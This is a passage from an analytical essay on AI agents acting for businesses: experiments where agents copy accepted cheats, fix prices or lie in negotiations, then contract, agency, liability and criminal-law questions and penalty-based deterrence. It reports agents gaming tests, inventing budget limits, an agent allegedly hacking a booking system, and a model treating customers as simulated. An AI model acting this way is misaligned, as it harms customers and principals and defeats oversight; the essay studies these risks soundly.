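Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was marked as accepted. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on the second problem in these networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread.

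About four-fifths of the agents ran on one small model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a buyer cannot infer much about whether a model will cheat from its developer's name.

The comparison with business is worth taking seriously, even though cheating on a programming test is not a crime and these agents were not trying to make money. Sales agents might share a record of successful deals, just as Vaid's agents shared accepted code. If one agent closed a sale with a false promise, others might copy it, even if nobody ordered the fraud and the first agent made the promise by mistake.

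### Are the experiments misleading?

Models may behave worse in simulations because they detect that the setting is simulated and nobody will get hurt. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Petersson replied that nobody knows whether models can reliably tell a test from real business. That is a good reason to keep testing, but it does not show that a model would fix prices in a real shop. Unlike a human shopkeeper, a deployed agent might also mistake real customers for simulated ones.

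The instructions may also invite misconduct. An agent that cheats after being told only to maximise profit has arguably done what it was asked, and an employer could add that it must obey the law. Such additions help. Keppo and colleagues found that pricing agents respond to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, and Köbis and colleagues found that specific prohibitions reduced dishonesty but usually did not eliminate it. But every agent in Vaid's experiments had a rule against cheating, and most broke it once they saw a cheat accepted. Fish and colleagues' prompts were also ordinary enough that a real retailer might write them.

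A more serious limitation for studying deterrence is that these agents and their owners faced no fines from a competition authority. Nerantzi and Sartor's rational agent would also fix prices if it expected a profit and no penalty. The simulations therefore provide little evidence of what the same agents would do if they expected to lose more than they gained.

### Evidence from real businesses

British regulators discussed misconduct by agents in a March 2026 paper on agentic AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that some of the models involved were already in commercial use, but that the misconduct occurred in simulations. Keppo and colleagues write that there is little public data because companies have only recently begun using language models to set prices. This may soon change, since Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the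 businesses that have adopted generative AI for pricing.

The closest real evidence does not establish that profit-seeking agents break rules when it pays. Margins rose at German petrol stations, but that does not prove an unlawful agreement. The agent in Anthropic's shop offered a guard less than the minimum wage, but apparently because it lacked information about the legal minimum.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that agents in real businesses behave lawfully. Companies rarely disclose how their pricing software works, and collusion is hard to detect from prices alone. Researchers detected the simulated cartels by reading the agents' emails and reasoning, but in a real business the company that profited would usually hold those records.

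## Who is bound, and who is liable, when an organisation's agent acts?

A company that lets an AI agent buy or sell on its behalf will usually have to honour the agent's contracts, including ones it never wanted. Liability is less certain when the agent harms somebody. The victim generally has to prove that a person or company was careless or that a product was defective, and the defendant usually holds the records that would show it. Criminal liability is the hardest to establish, because many economic crimes require an intention that perhaps nobody at the company had.

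### Contracts made by machines

American law recognised contracts made by software before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that almost every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without human review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody at either company knew of the deal or read its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also upholds these contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the party being bound. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that a company supplies the intention needed for a contract when it decides to use the system for transactions.

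In 1999, an electronic agent was typically a web shop that accepted orders at listed prices. An agent built on a language model may draft terms that nobody at the company has considered. Gervais and Nay do not think this changes the result. Human agents surprise their principals too, and courts ask whether the principal authorised that type of transaction.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which has no force until a country enacts it. The Model Law attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on their own rule. Under a narrow exception, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

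Singapore's highest court dealt with a surprise of this kind in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded using a program. A fault at the exchange cut off its price data, and B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the market rate, using a fallback price that its programmer had set for when there were too few orders. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had obviously traded by mistake.

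A mistake of this kind affects a contract only if the other party knew of it. Because a program has no knowledge, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake, so the contracts stood. The dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades.

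The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always respond to the same input in the same way. That reasoning would be hard to apply to a language-model agent, because nobody sets the agent's prices in advance and the programmer's beliefs would have little bearing on any particular deal. The dissenting judge's test would be easier to apply.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for a statement by its chatbot. The chatbot had told a customer that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, which was against the airline's policy. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada appeared to argue that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The decision does not bind other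 courts, but few of them seem likely to accept that argument.

### An order ten times too large

Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to spend up to $10,000 on desks, enough for 40 at $250 each. The agent orders 400, for $100,000, and the seller accepts.

A company is not released from an order its program placed just because no person approved it. The error rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, not a company whose own program orders too much.

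The outcome is likely to depend on what the seller could reasonably believe. An agent's "actual authority" is the power its principal gave it, which here stops at $10,000. "Apparent authority" can go further. It arises when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to believe that the agent may act. The company would almost certainly owe the full price if it had opened an account for the agent with $250,000 of credit and paid for similar orders before. It probably would not if it had told the seller about the limit. In the most likely case, where the seller knew only that the agent bought furniture for the company, Gervais and Nay would hold the company to the deal, because sellers could not otherwise rely on any AI buyer.

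Under the Model Law, the company would have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the order and that the seller knew or should have known this. The first point becomes harder to show as reports of overbuying accumulate. On the second, an order for 400 desks from a firm with 30 employees might be enough to warn the seller, but the same order from a university would not.

If the company must pay for the 360 desks it does not need, it loses whatever it cannot recover by returning or reselling them. A human buyer might have to cover that loss. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an agent who is authorised to spend $100 on a delivery but spends $150, and so owes the extra $50. An AI agent has nothing to pay with unless the law lets it hold assets. The company could try to recover the money from the developer, but *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*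 predicts that developers will disclaim any guarantee of perfect operation in their terms of service, as software companies do now.

Preventing an agent from exceeding its authority would be cheaper than settling who is liable afterwards. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* emphasises APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. An agent can buy from a website only if the seller's systems accept the order, so an API could state the buyer's spending limit and reject any order above it. This check is more reliable than a human agent's word about how much she may spend.

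An interface can check a price or a quantity much more easily than it can check what an agent says in a negotiation. Gervais and Nay ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence. All ended in agreement, but the agents regularly invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. An agent that lies like this could expose its principal to a claim for misrepresentation even if it stays within its budget.

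### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, agency is a relationship in which two persons agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent then owes the principal duties of loyalty and care. Software cannot consent, and nobody can sue it for breaking a duty.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, therefore says that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt describes this as the apparent consensus but notes that the Restatement limits its position to the present and cites only one article in support, although some earlier scholarship had argued the opposite. Some scholars disagree with the Restatement, pointing out that agency law was made for intelligent agents with discretion, who sometimes act against instructions. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar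 whom Kolt quotes, replies that agency law is least useful when a system is most autonomous, because a principal is not liable for acts outside the agent's actual or apparent authority.

Chesterman's point is a strong reason not to treat an AI agent as a legal agent. If a human agent exceeds her authority and the principal is not liable, the outsider can still sue her, but an outsider who dealt with an AI agent would have nobody to sue. Treating the AI agent as a tool avoids this problem, since the person who uses a tool is normally liable for what it does.

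The supplier of an AI system can still be a legal agent, because the supplier is a company. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected job applicant could sue the software firm Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. The ruling only allowed the claim to go ahead, but a firm that sells AI agents to do a customer's hiring or buying might face the same argument.

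Agency law also offers designers a list of problems they need to solve, such as how an agent should fill gaps in its instructions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* gives the example of an assistant told only to get an urgent document to a distant office by nine the next morning. She pays $150 for a courier when others charge $100 and $75. She has probably stayed within her implied authority, because her choice was reasonable given the urgency and the lack of detail. An AI purchasing agent similarly needs to judge what its principal would accept.

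Loyalty is harder to build in because the company that supplies an agent may have its own interests. Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, but buys at $450 because the agent's supplier has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty. The AI agent's purchase is within budget, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

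Agency law also encourages agents to reveal whom they represent. A human agent who hides the principal's existence becomes a party to the contract, so the seller can hold the agent to it. Because an AI agent cannot take on that liability, Riedl and Desai want developers to train AI agents to disclose their principals.

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work on AI agents. A bonus or a fine may not change what an AI agent does, and people may be unable to monitor an agent that works very fast and makes decisions they cannot interpret. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* argues that monitoring is more feasible than Kolt suggests, because agents have to act through interfaces that can record and restrict them. It also expresses doubts about penalties, whereas Nerantzi and Sartor think penalties could influence an economically rational agent. The more optimistic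 view of monitoring seems right for routine purchases, but less so for negotiation or pricing, where each recorded step may look harmless.

### Ways to claim for harm

Contract law does little for a person who never dealt with the company. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that an Australian asked an AI agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The person who lost the place might blame the user, the gym, the business that supplied the agent or the model's developer. In a more serious case, the victim would have four main types of claim under the common law, the judge-made law of countries such as the United States and Britain.

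| Claim | What the victim must prove | Who usually pays | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, took too little care and so caused foreseeable harm | Any developer, deployer or user who was careless | Standards of reasonable care are unsettled, and purely financial losses often do not count |
| Vicarious liability | An employee or agent committed a legal wrong in the course of the work | The employer or principal | An AI agent is not an employee and cannot commit a legal wrong itself |
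| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | The manufacturer, and sometimes other sellers | The agent may count as a service, and purely financial losses are usually excluded |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity caused the harm | Whoever carries out the activity | Courts reserve it for unusual dangers, such as blasting |

Negligence is the most widely available of these. A deployer might be negligent if it gave an untested agent access to its bank account, and a developer might be if it ignored signs that its agent deceived customers. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as a way to govern the developers of foundation models, for which there is little advance regulation. The main difficulty is that nobody has settled what reasonable care with an AI agent involves. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks negligence can still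 push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

A victim may not need to understand the model to show fault. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. The same reasoning would work for an agent that pays the same invoice 50 times, but it would not help much with an unusually high price, which could have an innocent explanation.

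Vicarious liability would suit victims better, because an employer pays for an employee's wrongs even if the employer was careful. Gervais and Nay want courts to apply the same logic to AI agents. The agent's instructions would define the scope of its work, so a company that told its agent to "optimize pricing" would be liable for a wider range of conduct than a company that told its agent to match a competitor's price. But if a program is only a tool, it cannot commit a wrong for which the company could be liable. A court that adopted this proposal would have to judge the agent's conduct as though a person had done it. That would be sensible, but it goes beyond applying existing law.

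Product liability does not require proof of carelessness, although American courts often judge a design by whether a safer alternative was reasonable. Courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, so these rules did not cover it. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot after a 14-year-old user killed himself. Gervais and Nay see this as part of a shift towards examining how companies design AI systems to behave, but they warn against reading too much into the ruling, which only allowed the claims to proceed. The case also concerned a consumer product, whereas an agent that a software firm adapts for a single bank looks much more like a service.

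General strict liability would be the broadest rule, since even a careful company would be liable. Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to impose it on AI developers if they see AI as socially useful. That is probably right for agents that order stationery or negotiate discounts, because they don't pose the kind of danger that explosives do.

### Changes in Europe and California

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These powers should help people who cannot inspect a model themselves.

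The directive will do much less for the victims of economic agents. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes property used solely for professional purposes, and any data used for professional purposes, even if the data also has private uses. It would not compensate a supplier deceived by a negotiating agent or a shopper who paid too much because of a pricing agent.

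The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so these claims still depend on national law.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, draw a similar conclusion from Gervais and Nay's paper for civil cases generally, that autonomy should not in itself leave a gap in responsibility. Under AB 316, defendants can still dispute causation, blame somebody else or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. They can therefore make much the same point as the barred defence by saying that nobody could have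 foreseen what the agent would do.

Courts have not yet given much guidance. In August 2026 Axios counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, and others accusing health insurers of using AI to deny care that doctors had recommended. It reported no judgment against a company for a harmful strategy that an agent had chosen on its own.

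### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Negligence covers only foreseeable harm, so a defendant can argue that if the people who built a system cannot predict its behaviour, a reasonable person is unlikely to predict it either. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, attributes this reasoning to the lawyer Yavar Bathaee and finds similar arguments in the work of several other scholars. Some of them add that an agent's unforeseeable act may break the causal link between a person's mistake and the harm.

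Liability depends largely on how precisely someone has to foresee the harm. Abungu, who is affiliated with the Institute for Law and AI, borrows an example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they created the same range of risks. Similarly, a developer might be unable to predict an agent's particular mistake but know that the agent makes mistakes of that kind.

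American courts consider foreseeability at up to three stages. A judge decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. A jury then normally decides whether the defendant breached that duty and whether the harm was closely enough connected to the breach. Abungu is mainly concerned about the judge's decision on duty, because a case that fails there never reaches a jury. Some states, such as Arizona and Wisconsin, have removed foreseeability from that decision, while others, such as New York, look closely at the facts of the case.

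Abungu imagines a hospital that lets an agent schedule operations. The agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. Under an approach like New York's, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated how the agent would interact with that hospital's data, and the judge might dismiss the case. Abungu would have judges accept a broad category as foreseeable: any personal injury caused by the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent. The developer could still tell the jury that this particular death was unforeseeable.

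The justification is that developers chose to make their systems unpredictable. Engineers define a problem by its inputs and outputs and leave out the rest. The specification for a coffee machine, for example, covers water, beans and coffee, but not where the beans come from. Abungu argues that developers similarly leave out the reasons for a model's decisions when they choose large neural networks over simpler models that people can inspect, such as decision trees. Developers choose large networks because they perform better, and it would be unfair if the resulting opacity protected developers from liability.

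Developers could reply that some unpredictability is inherent in the technology, that they spend heavily on making models easier to interpret, and that the whole industry builds models this way. Abungu answers that interpretability still comes second to performance, and that courts have often found an industry's customs careless. These answers are fair, but a stronger objection is that no decision tree can negotiate with a supplier or run a shop, so developers often had to choose between building an opaque agent and building none. A court applying negligence law would then have to decide whether building one was unreasonable. If it was not, making the developer pay anyway would amount to strict liability. The argument about choice is therefore a good reason to let a jury hear the case, but not enough to decide it for the victim.

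By Abungu's account, Gabriel Weil would also hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, likewise thinks the category of harm need only be foreseeable. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to dropping foreseeability from the test for whether a duty exists, partly because nobody can take precautions against an unforeseeable harm. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter later in the case, and that even a general threat of liability could encourage developers to use more transparent designs.

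Gervais and Nay rely more on evidence about agents. They gave an agent a programming task and sabotaged the task with missing files, blocked permissions and similar faults. In 50 trials, the agent changed its methods but never switched to a different goal. They argue that companies that know about such persistence, and about the deception in the simulated negotiations, cannot call the results a freak accident. In their view, once a risk is well documented, using an agent in a sensitive field without safeguards may be reckless, which is worse than negligent.

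The experiments are too limited to show much by themselves. Persistence in setting up a web server is not evidence that an agent will break the law, and an AI coding agent designed, ran and initially evaluated both experiments with little human help. But a court could instead consider the many examples that Anthropic, Andon Labs and others had published by late 2026 of agents lying to suppliers or fixing prices in simulations. A company that deploys a profit-seeking agent today would struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen the agent lying to a customer.

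Juries may still be lenient towards the company. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people read about a human who set an innocent goal and an AI system that pursued it by illegal means. They rated the AI system as more of a cause of the harm, more to blame and better able to foresee the result than the human. Jurors who think this way may direct their blame at the AI system, which cannot pay damages.

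Abungu's proposal to relax the test of foreseeability covers only personal injury, but the usual harm from a pricing or trading agent is financial. Negligence law seldom compensates a stranger for purely financial loss, however foreseeable, so relaxing the test would not solve the largest problem for victims of economic agents. They would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on misrepresentation, consumer protection, competition and market abuse.

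### Spoofing and the missing intention

Spoofing shows why some of these rules are hard to apply to agents. Suppose a trader wants to buy 1,000 shares priced at €10.00. She first places orders to sell 50,000 shares at €10.03, which she intends to cancel. Other traders see what looks like heavy supply and lower their prices. She buys her 1,000 shares at €9.95, saving €50, and cancels the large orders before anyone accepts them. A program could repeat this hundreds of times a day.

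Only her intention to cancel makes this a crime. Nerantzi and Sartor compare this to taking someone's bicycle, which is theft only if the taker means to keep it. They also discuss "pinging", in which a trader places and cancels many orders to find out what prices others would accept.

Navinder Sarao's intention was easy to prove because he had asked a programmer to customise his trading software so that his large sell orders would move away whenever the market price came near them. Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in Britain, pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. How far he caused the 2010 flash crash is less clear, because American regulators originally attributed the crash mainly to one investor's huge automated sale.

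An agent told only to make a profit could arrive at the same strategy by accident. It might cancel a large sell order, then buy at a lower price than usual, and learn to repeat this. Its order record might look just like Sarao's, but there would be no message asking a programmer for such a strategy.

Nerantzi and Sartor call such a case a hard AI crime if it meets four conditions:

1. The agent chooses for itself how to pursue its goal.
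2. No human takes part in its decisions, although humans set the goal in advance.
3. None of the people who made, sold or used the agent intended the crime or could reasonably have foreseen it.
4. If the crime depends on a purpose, the agent acted with that purpose.

Nerantzi and Sartor argue that an advanced agent can meet the last condition because it can intend to mislead the market as a means of making a profit, much as a person can. A simpler program might only have learned that cancelled orders tend to come before cheap purchases, without representing other traders. It might not qualify as an AI criminal, even though it would do the market just as much harm.

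### Did the deployer choose the risk?

The condition that nobody could have foreseen the crime is the most controversial. On one view there is no gap in responsibility, because the people who released an unpredictable agent chose to take the risk. Nerantzi and Sartor call this "foreseeable unforeseeability". Without this principle, a company could avoid responsibility by pointing to its agent's autonomy.

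Gervais and Nay develop a version of this argument from the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes. Under the Code, a person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if she does not know exactly how the harm will happen. A trading firm that knew its agent might manipulate the market, and deployed it without safeguards, could be reckless in this sense. If the firm avoided testing the agent so that it would not find out, courts might treat it as if it had known. Gervais and Nay also suggest that legislatures could make it a crime to deploy an inadequately controlled agent in certain high-risk fields, even if no harm follows.

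This argument is convincing for crimes that require only recklessness, but spoofing is not one of them. American law requires an intention to cancel the order, and the EU's directive on criminal market abuse requires manipulation to be intentional. A manager who knew that an agent might spoof and hoped it would not was reckless, but did not intend any order to be cancelled. Some European legal systems also treat a person who foresees and accepts a result as intending it, so the same manager might be guilty in some countries but not in others.

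The law should also permit some risk. Nerantzi and Sartor point out that the benefits of autonomous agents may justify some unforeseeable harm, under the doctrine of "admissible risk". In their view, punishing people because any agent might conceivably do harm would be liability without fault, which is acceptable in civil law but not in criminal law.

Prosecuting the company instead of its staff would only partly help. American courts can convict a corporation by attributing an employee's state of mind to it, or by combining what several employees knew. If no employee intended the manipulation, there is no intention to attribute, and combining their knowledge does not create one. German law leaves less room for treating corporations as criminals.

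The gap is real but smaller than the phrase "hard AI crime" suggests, and it is largest for crimes that depend on intention. It shrinks as evidence about agents' misconduct accumulates, because fewer companies can say they had no warning. Regulators can also often act without a criminal conviction. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, for example, they can penalise a firm for misleading orders without proving that anyone intended to deceive.

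Nerantzi and Sartor do not want to close the gap by criminally punishing people who are not culpable, because that would be unjust. They are more concerned that civil and administrative penalties may be too small to prevent the conduct. A firm that makes €5 million from spoofing and pays €3 million in fines and damages is still €2 million better off. They therefore treat the problem as one of deterrence and propose penalties that the agent would factor into its decisions.

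## Could penalties deter the agent itself?

An AI agent that counts fines as losses might avoid a crime for the same reason that it avoids an unprofitable trade. Nerantzi and Sartor base their proposal on this idea, arguing that the economic theory of crime would describe a *machina economica* well even though it describes people badly. The penalty would deter the agent only if the agent expects to get caught often enough and somebody has included the penalty in its calculation. That somebody is normally a company, which would probably also pay the fine, so in practice the law may deter the company more than the machine.

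### Crime as a calculation

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. The expected utility of an offence is:

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

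Here Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the fine (or the money equivalent of another punishment) and U the offender's utility function. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive.

Raising p is expensive because it takes more police, prosecutors and judges, whereas a fine mostly moves money from the offender to the state. Posner (1985), in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, gives the example of an expected punishment of $1,000. A state can impose it with a guaranteed $1,000 fine, a 10% chance of a $10,000 fine, or a 0.1% chance of a $1 million fine. If collecting fines cost nothing, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few offenders and fine them enormous sums. Few offenders could pay such fines, which is one reason states also use prison.

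The best mix of certainty and severity in punishment depends on how offenders treat risk. Judges often say that certainty deters more than severity, but in Becker's theory this holds only if offenders like risk. If they dislike it, a 10% larger fine deters more than a 10% higher chance of conviction. Large, rare penalties might therefore work well on AI agents, since all 12 models that Buchanan and Foster tested on investment portfolios were averse to risk. Other tests found models closer to risk-neutral, so relying on this would be unwise.

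Becker looked for the policy that minimised the sum of the net harm from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them. Beyond some point, preventing one more crime costs more than the harm it avoids, so he did not aim to eliminate crime. According to the Encyclopedia of Law and Economics, this approach turns criminal law into a way of assessing harm and making offenders compensate for it.

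### Pricing harm and preventing it

Civil law often works like this already. It makes people pay for the harm they cause and lets them decide whether to continue. Suppose a factory earns €1 million from a process that does €600,000 of damage to its neighbours. After compensating them in full, the owner still gains €400,000 and the neighbours are no worse off, so the factory carries on. If the damage were €1.2 million, the owner would stop.

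Posner thinks compensation is too small a penalty for crimes such as theft and price-fixing, which transfer wealth without creating any. A thief could have bargained with the owner, so the law should make stealing worse than buying. In Posner's example, a jewel is worth $1,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a thief. Damages of $1,000 would leave the thief $9,000 ahead, and damages of $10,000 would make the thief indifferent between stealing and buying. Posner therefore suggests a larger sum, such as $11,000. Nerantzi and Sartor call such a penalty "gain-annulling".

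The jewel example assumes that the thief always gets caught. For other cases Posner divides by the probability of capture:

D = L / p

D is the amount the offender should pay, and L is the harm plus any extra needed to make the offence unprofitable. If L is $10,000 and the authorities catch one offender in ten, D is $100,000. If firms each make €5 million from spoofing and regulators catch one in five, each firm caught must lose more than €25 million to make spoofing unprofitable on average.

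Nerantzi and Sartor take from Posner the aim of complete deterrence, with zero as the ideal crime rate. But Posner argues that if carelessly injuring someone with a car carried the death penalty, people would drive too slowly or not at all, for fear of an accident or a wrongful conviction. Posner would therefore cap penalties at a level that leaves some crimes undeterred.

Nerantzi and Sartor also accept a cap on penalties, because a court might blame an innocent agent and because breaking a rule is sometimes justified, as when a lost hiker takes food from an empty cabin to avoid starving (Posner's example). An agent without moral judgement may not recognise an emergency, but with a capped penalty it would still break the rule if the benefit were large enough. They call this an imperfect proxy for a legal defence. It seems a very poor one for an agent that counts only its user's interests,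 because such an agent would treat a huge profit as just as good a reason to break the law as saving a stranger's life.

### Why the theory might suit machines better

Critics of Becker's theory say that people do not behave as it assumes, because offenders have poor information and weigh costs and benefits badly, and the prospect of punishment may not outweigh the attractions of the crime. Posner thought most potential criminals were rational enough to deter, but the studies he cites found a fairly weak response, in which increasing prison sentences by 10% would typically reduce crime by less than 10%.

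Becker's theory also conflicts with the rights of the people it would punish. The efficient penalty depends on how hard an offence is to detect, so two equally blameworthy people could receive very different sentences. Hegel complained that punishing people only to deter others treats them like dogs threatened with a stick. Nerantzi and Sartor agree with this criticism and do not want to apply the theory to people.

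They argue that neither problem arises with a *machina economica*, because its designers build it to maximise expected utility and it has no moral rights that a penalty could violate. It also cannot respond to the moral message of criminal punishment as people can, so changing its expected costs is "the best we can do for now".

The claim about rationality is only partly convincing. Leading models calculate well when given the odds, but a trading agent is not given its chance of getting caught, so its information is as poor as a human offender's. Wording and emotional prompts can also change a model's choices, so developers do not always get the rational optimiser they aimed for.

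The argument about rights holds for the machine, but a fine also takes money from people. A company might have to pay €25 million for a €5 million manipulation that nobody there ordered or foresaw. Nerantzi and Sartor would keep the new penalties outside criminal law, which should spare the company the stigma of a conviction, but its owners could still object that the fine is out of proportion to anything they did wrong.

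### The spoofing agent's calculation

Nerantzi and Sartor illustrate deterrence with a trading agent that can either manipulate the market or trade lawfully. Manipulation earns it 10 units of utility, and the authorities have a 20% chance of detecting it. If they do, the agent keeps the 10 units but loses 2 through damage to its reputation, leaving 8. Lawful trading always earns 2.

Without a penalty, the expected utility of manipulation is (0.2 × 8) + (0.8 × 10) = 9.6. Lawful trading is worth only 2, so the agent manipulates.

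Nerantzi and Sartor then add a penalty of 100 for detected manipulation. The agent's utility if detected falls from 8 to −92, and the expected utility of manipulation becomes (0.2 × −92) + (0.8 × 10) = −10.4. The agent now trades lawfully, but it has not learned that manipulation is wrong and would resume it if the penalty were removed.

The following extensions of the arithmetic are not from their article. If the probability of detection is p and the penalty is F, manipulation is worth 10 − 2p − pF. The agent prefers lawful trading when this is less than 2, which requires F to be greater than 8/p − 2.

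| Probability of detection | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14 |
| 20% | 38 |
| 10% | 78 |
| 5% | 158 |
| 1% | 798 |

At 20% detection, a penalty of 100 is more than twice as large as needed. But it no longer deters the agent if detection falls below about 7.8%, and at 5% detection the penalty must exceed 158.

The relevant probability is the chance that the penalty is actually paid, which depends on every earlier step, including detection and proof. Nerantzi and Sartor would penalise only intentional conduct by the agent, partly to avoid discouraging useful activity. If regulators noticed 20% of manipulations but could prove the agent's intention in only half of them, the probability of payment would be 10% and the penalty would have to exceed 78 to deter the agent.

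Whether a penalty deters the agent also depends on the potential gain. If manipulation earned 25 instead of 10, it would be worth 4.6 to the agent under a penalty of 100 and a 20% chance of detection, so the agent would manipulate. The law would therefore have to increase the penalty with the potential gain, as competition authorities do when they base fines on a company's sales.

Penalties can also deter lawful trading if the authorities make mistakes. If they wrongly punished 2% of lawful trades with a penalty of 100, the expected loss of 2 per trade would cancel the benefit of trading lawfully. With any more mistakes, the agent would do better not to trade.

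### Putting the penalty into the agent

A trading agent that learns from its results will not, on its own, learn much from fines. A spoofed order can make money within seconds, but Sarao pleaded guilty six years after the flash crash. By the time a firm pays a fine, its agent may have made millions of trades, and nothing in its trading record connects the fine with a particular order. The firm may also have replaced the agent.

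The agent therefore has to take the expected penalty into account when it chooses an action. To do this, it needs to know which conduct the law forbids and what the penalty is, recognise when its own plan amounts to that conduct, and estimate the chance of detection. Recognising spoofing is unusual because the offence depends on the agent's own intention to cancel the order, so a system that checks orders one at a time would miss it.

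If an agent has an explicit utility function, a programmer could subtract the expected penalty from it. An agent built on a language model usually has no such function. A developer could instead describe the penalties in its instructions, penalise simulated offences during training, or have separate software score each plan before the agent carries it out. Instructions are the cheapest method but probably the least reliable, as Anthropic found with the first agent in its shop. Only experiments can show whether agents respond to penalties they read about.

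Nerantzi and Sartor would require deployers of economically rational agents to maintain a compliance mechanism where suitable technology exists. The mechanism could add expected penalties to the agent's calculation, or it could block unlawful actions outright, as in the *machina legalis*. A combined version would forbid the most serious crimes absolutely and assign heavy penalties to lesser ones in the agent's calculation.

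This duty would make the vague standard of reasonable care somewhat more specific. A court could ask whether the deployer had installed a mechanism, whether it covered the relevant offences and whether anyone had tested it. But the duty would apply only if suitable technology exists, which could excuse many deployers. They could argue that no reliable mechanism was available for a language-model agent, and in 2026 that argument would often have merit.

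### Who pays?

An AI agent has no money of its own under current law. Nerantzi and Sartor suggest that the agent's users might ultimately pay the sanctions because they chose to use it, whether or not they were at fault. They mention this only briefly and refer to civil-law sanctions, so it is not entirely clear who would pay a penalty that cancels out the gain, such as the 100 in their example.

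The idea of making one party pay for another's crimes is much older than AI. Posner notes that societies such as Anglo-Saxon England controlled crime largely through fixed payments, with some success. An offender's relatives had to pay if he could not, so fines could exceed what one person owned. It also helped that people had little privacy, so offenders were often caught. A company that pays for its agent's offences is in a similar position to those relatives, but it has far more control over the agent's behaviour than most people have over their relatives' behaviour.

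Collective payment works only if the group has enough money. A trading firm with assets of 100 cannot lose more than 100, so a penalty of 158 would affect it no more than a penalty of 100. Posner adds that insurance seldom covers deliberate wrongdoing, because people who could insure against fines would have less reason to avoid them. Some insurers might cover an agent's crime if no person intended it. That would help pay the penalty but weaken the owner's reason to prevent the crime, unless the insurer charged more for badly controlled agents.

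### Agents that do not value money

Kolt doubts that penalties would work on AI agents because such agents do not by default value money or personal freedom. Fines, prison sentences and social disgrace threaten a human agent with the loss of something she wants, but it is unclear what they would threaten an AI agent with.

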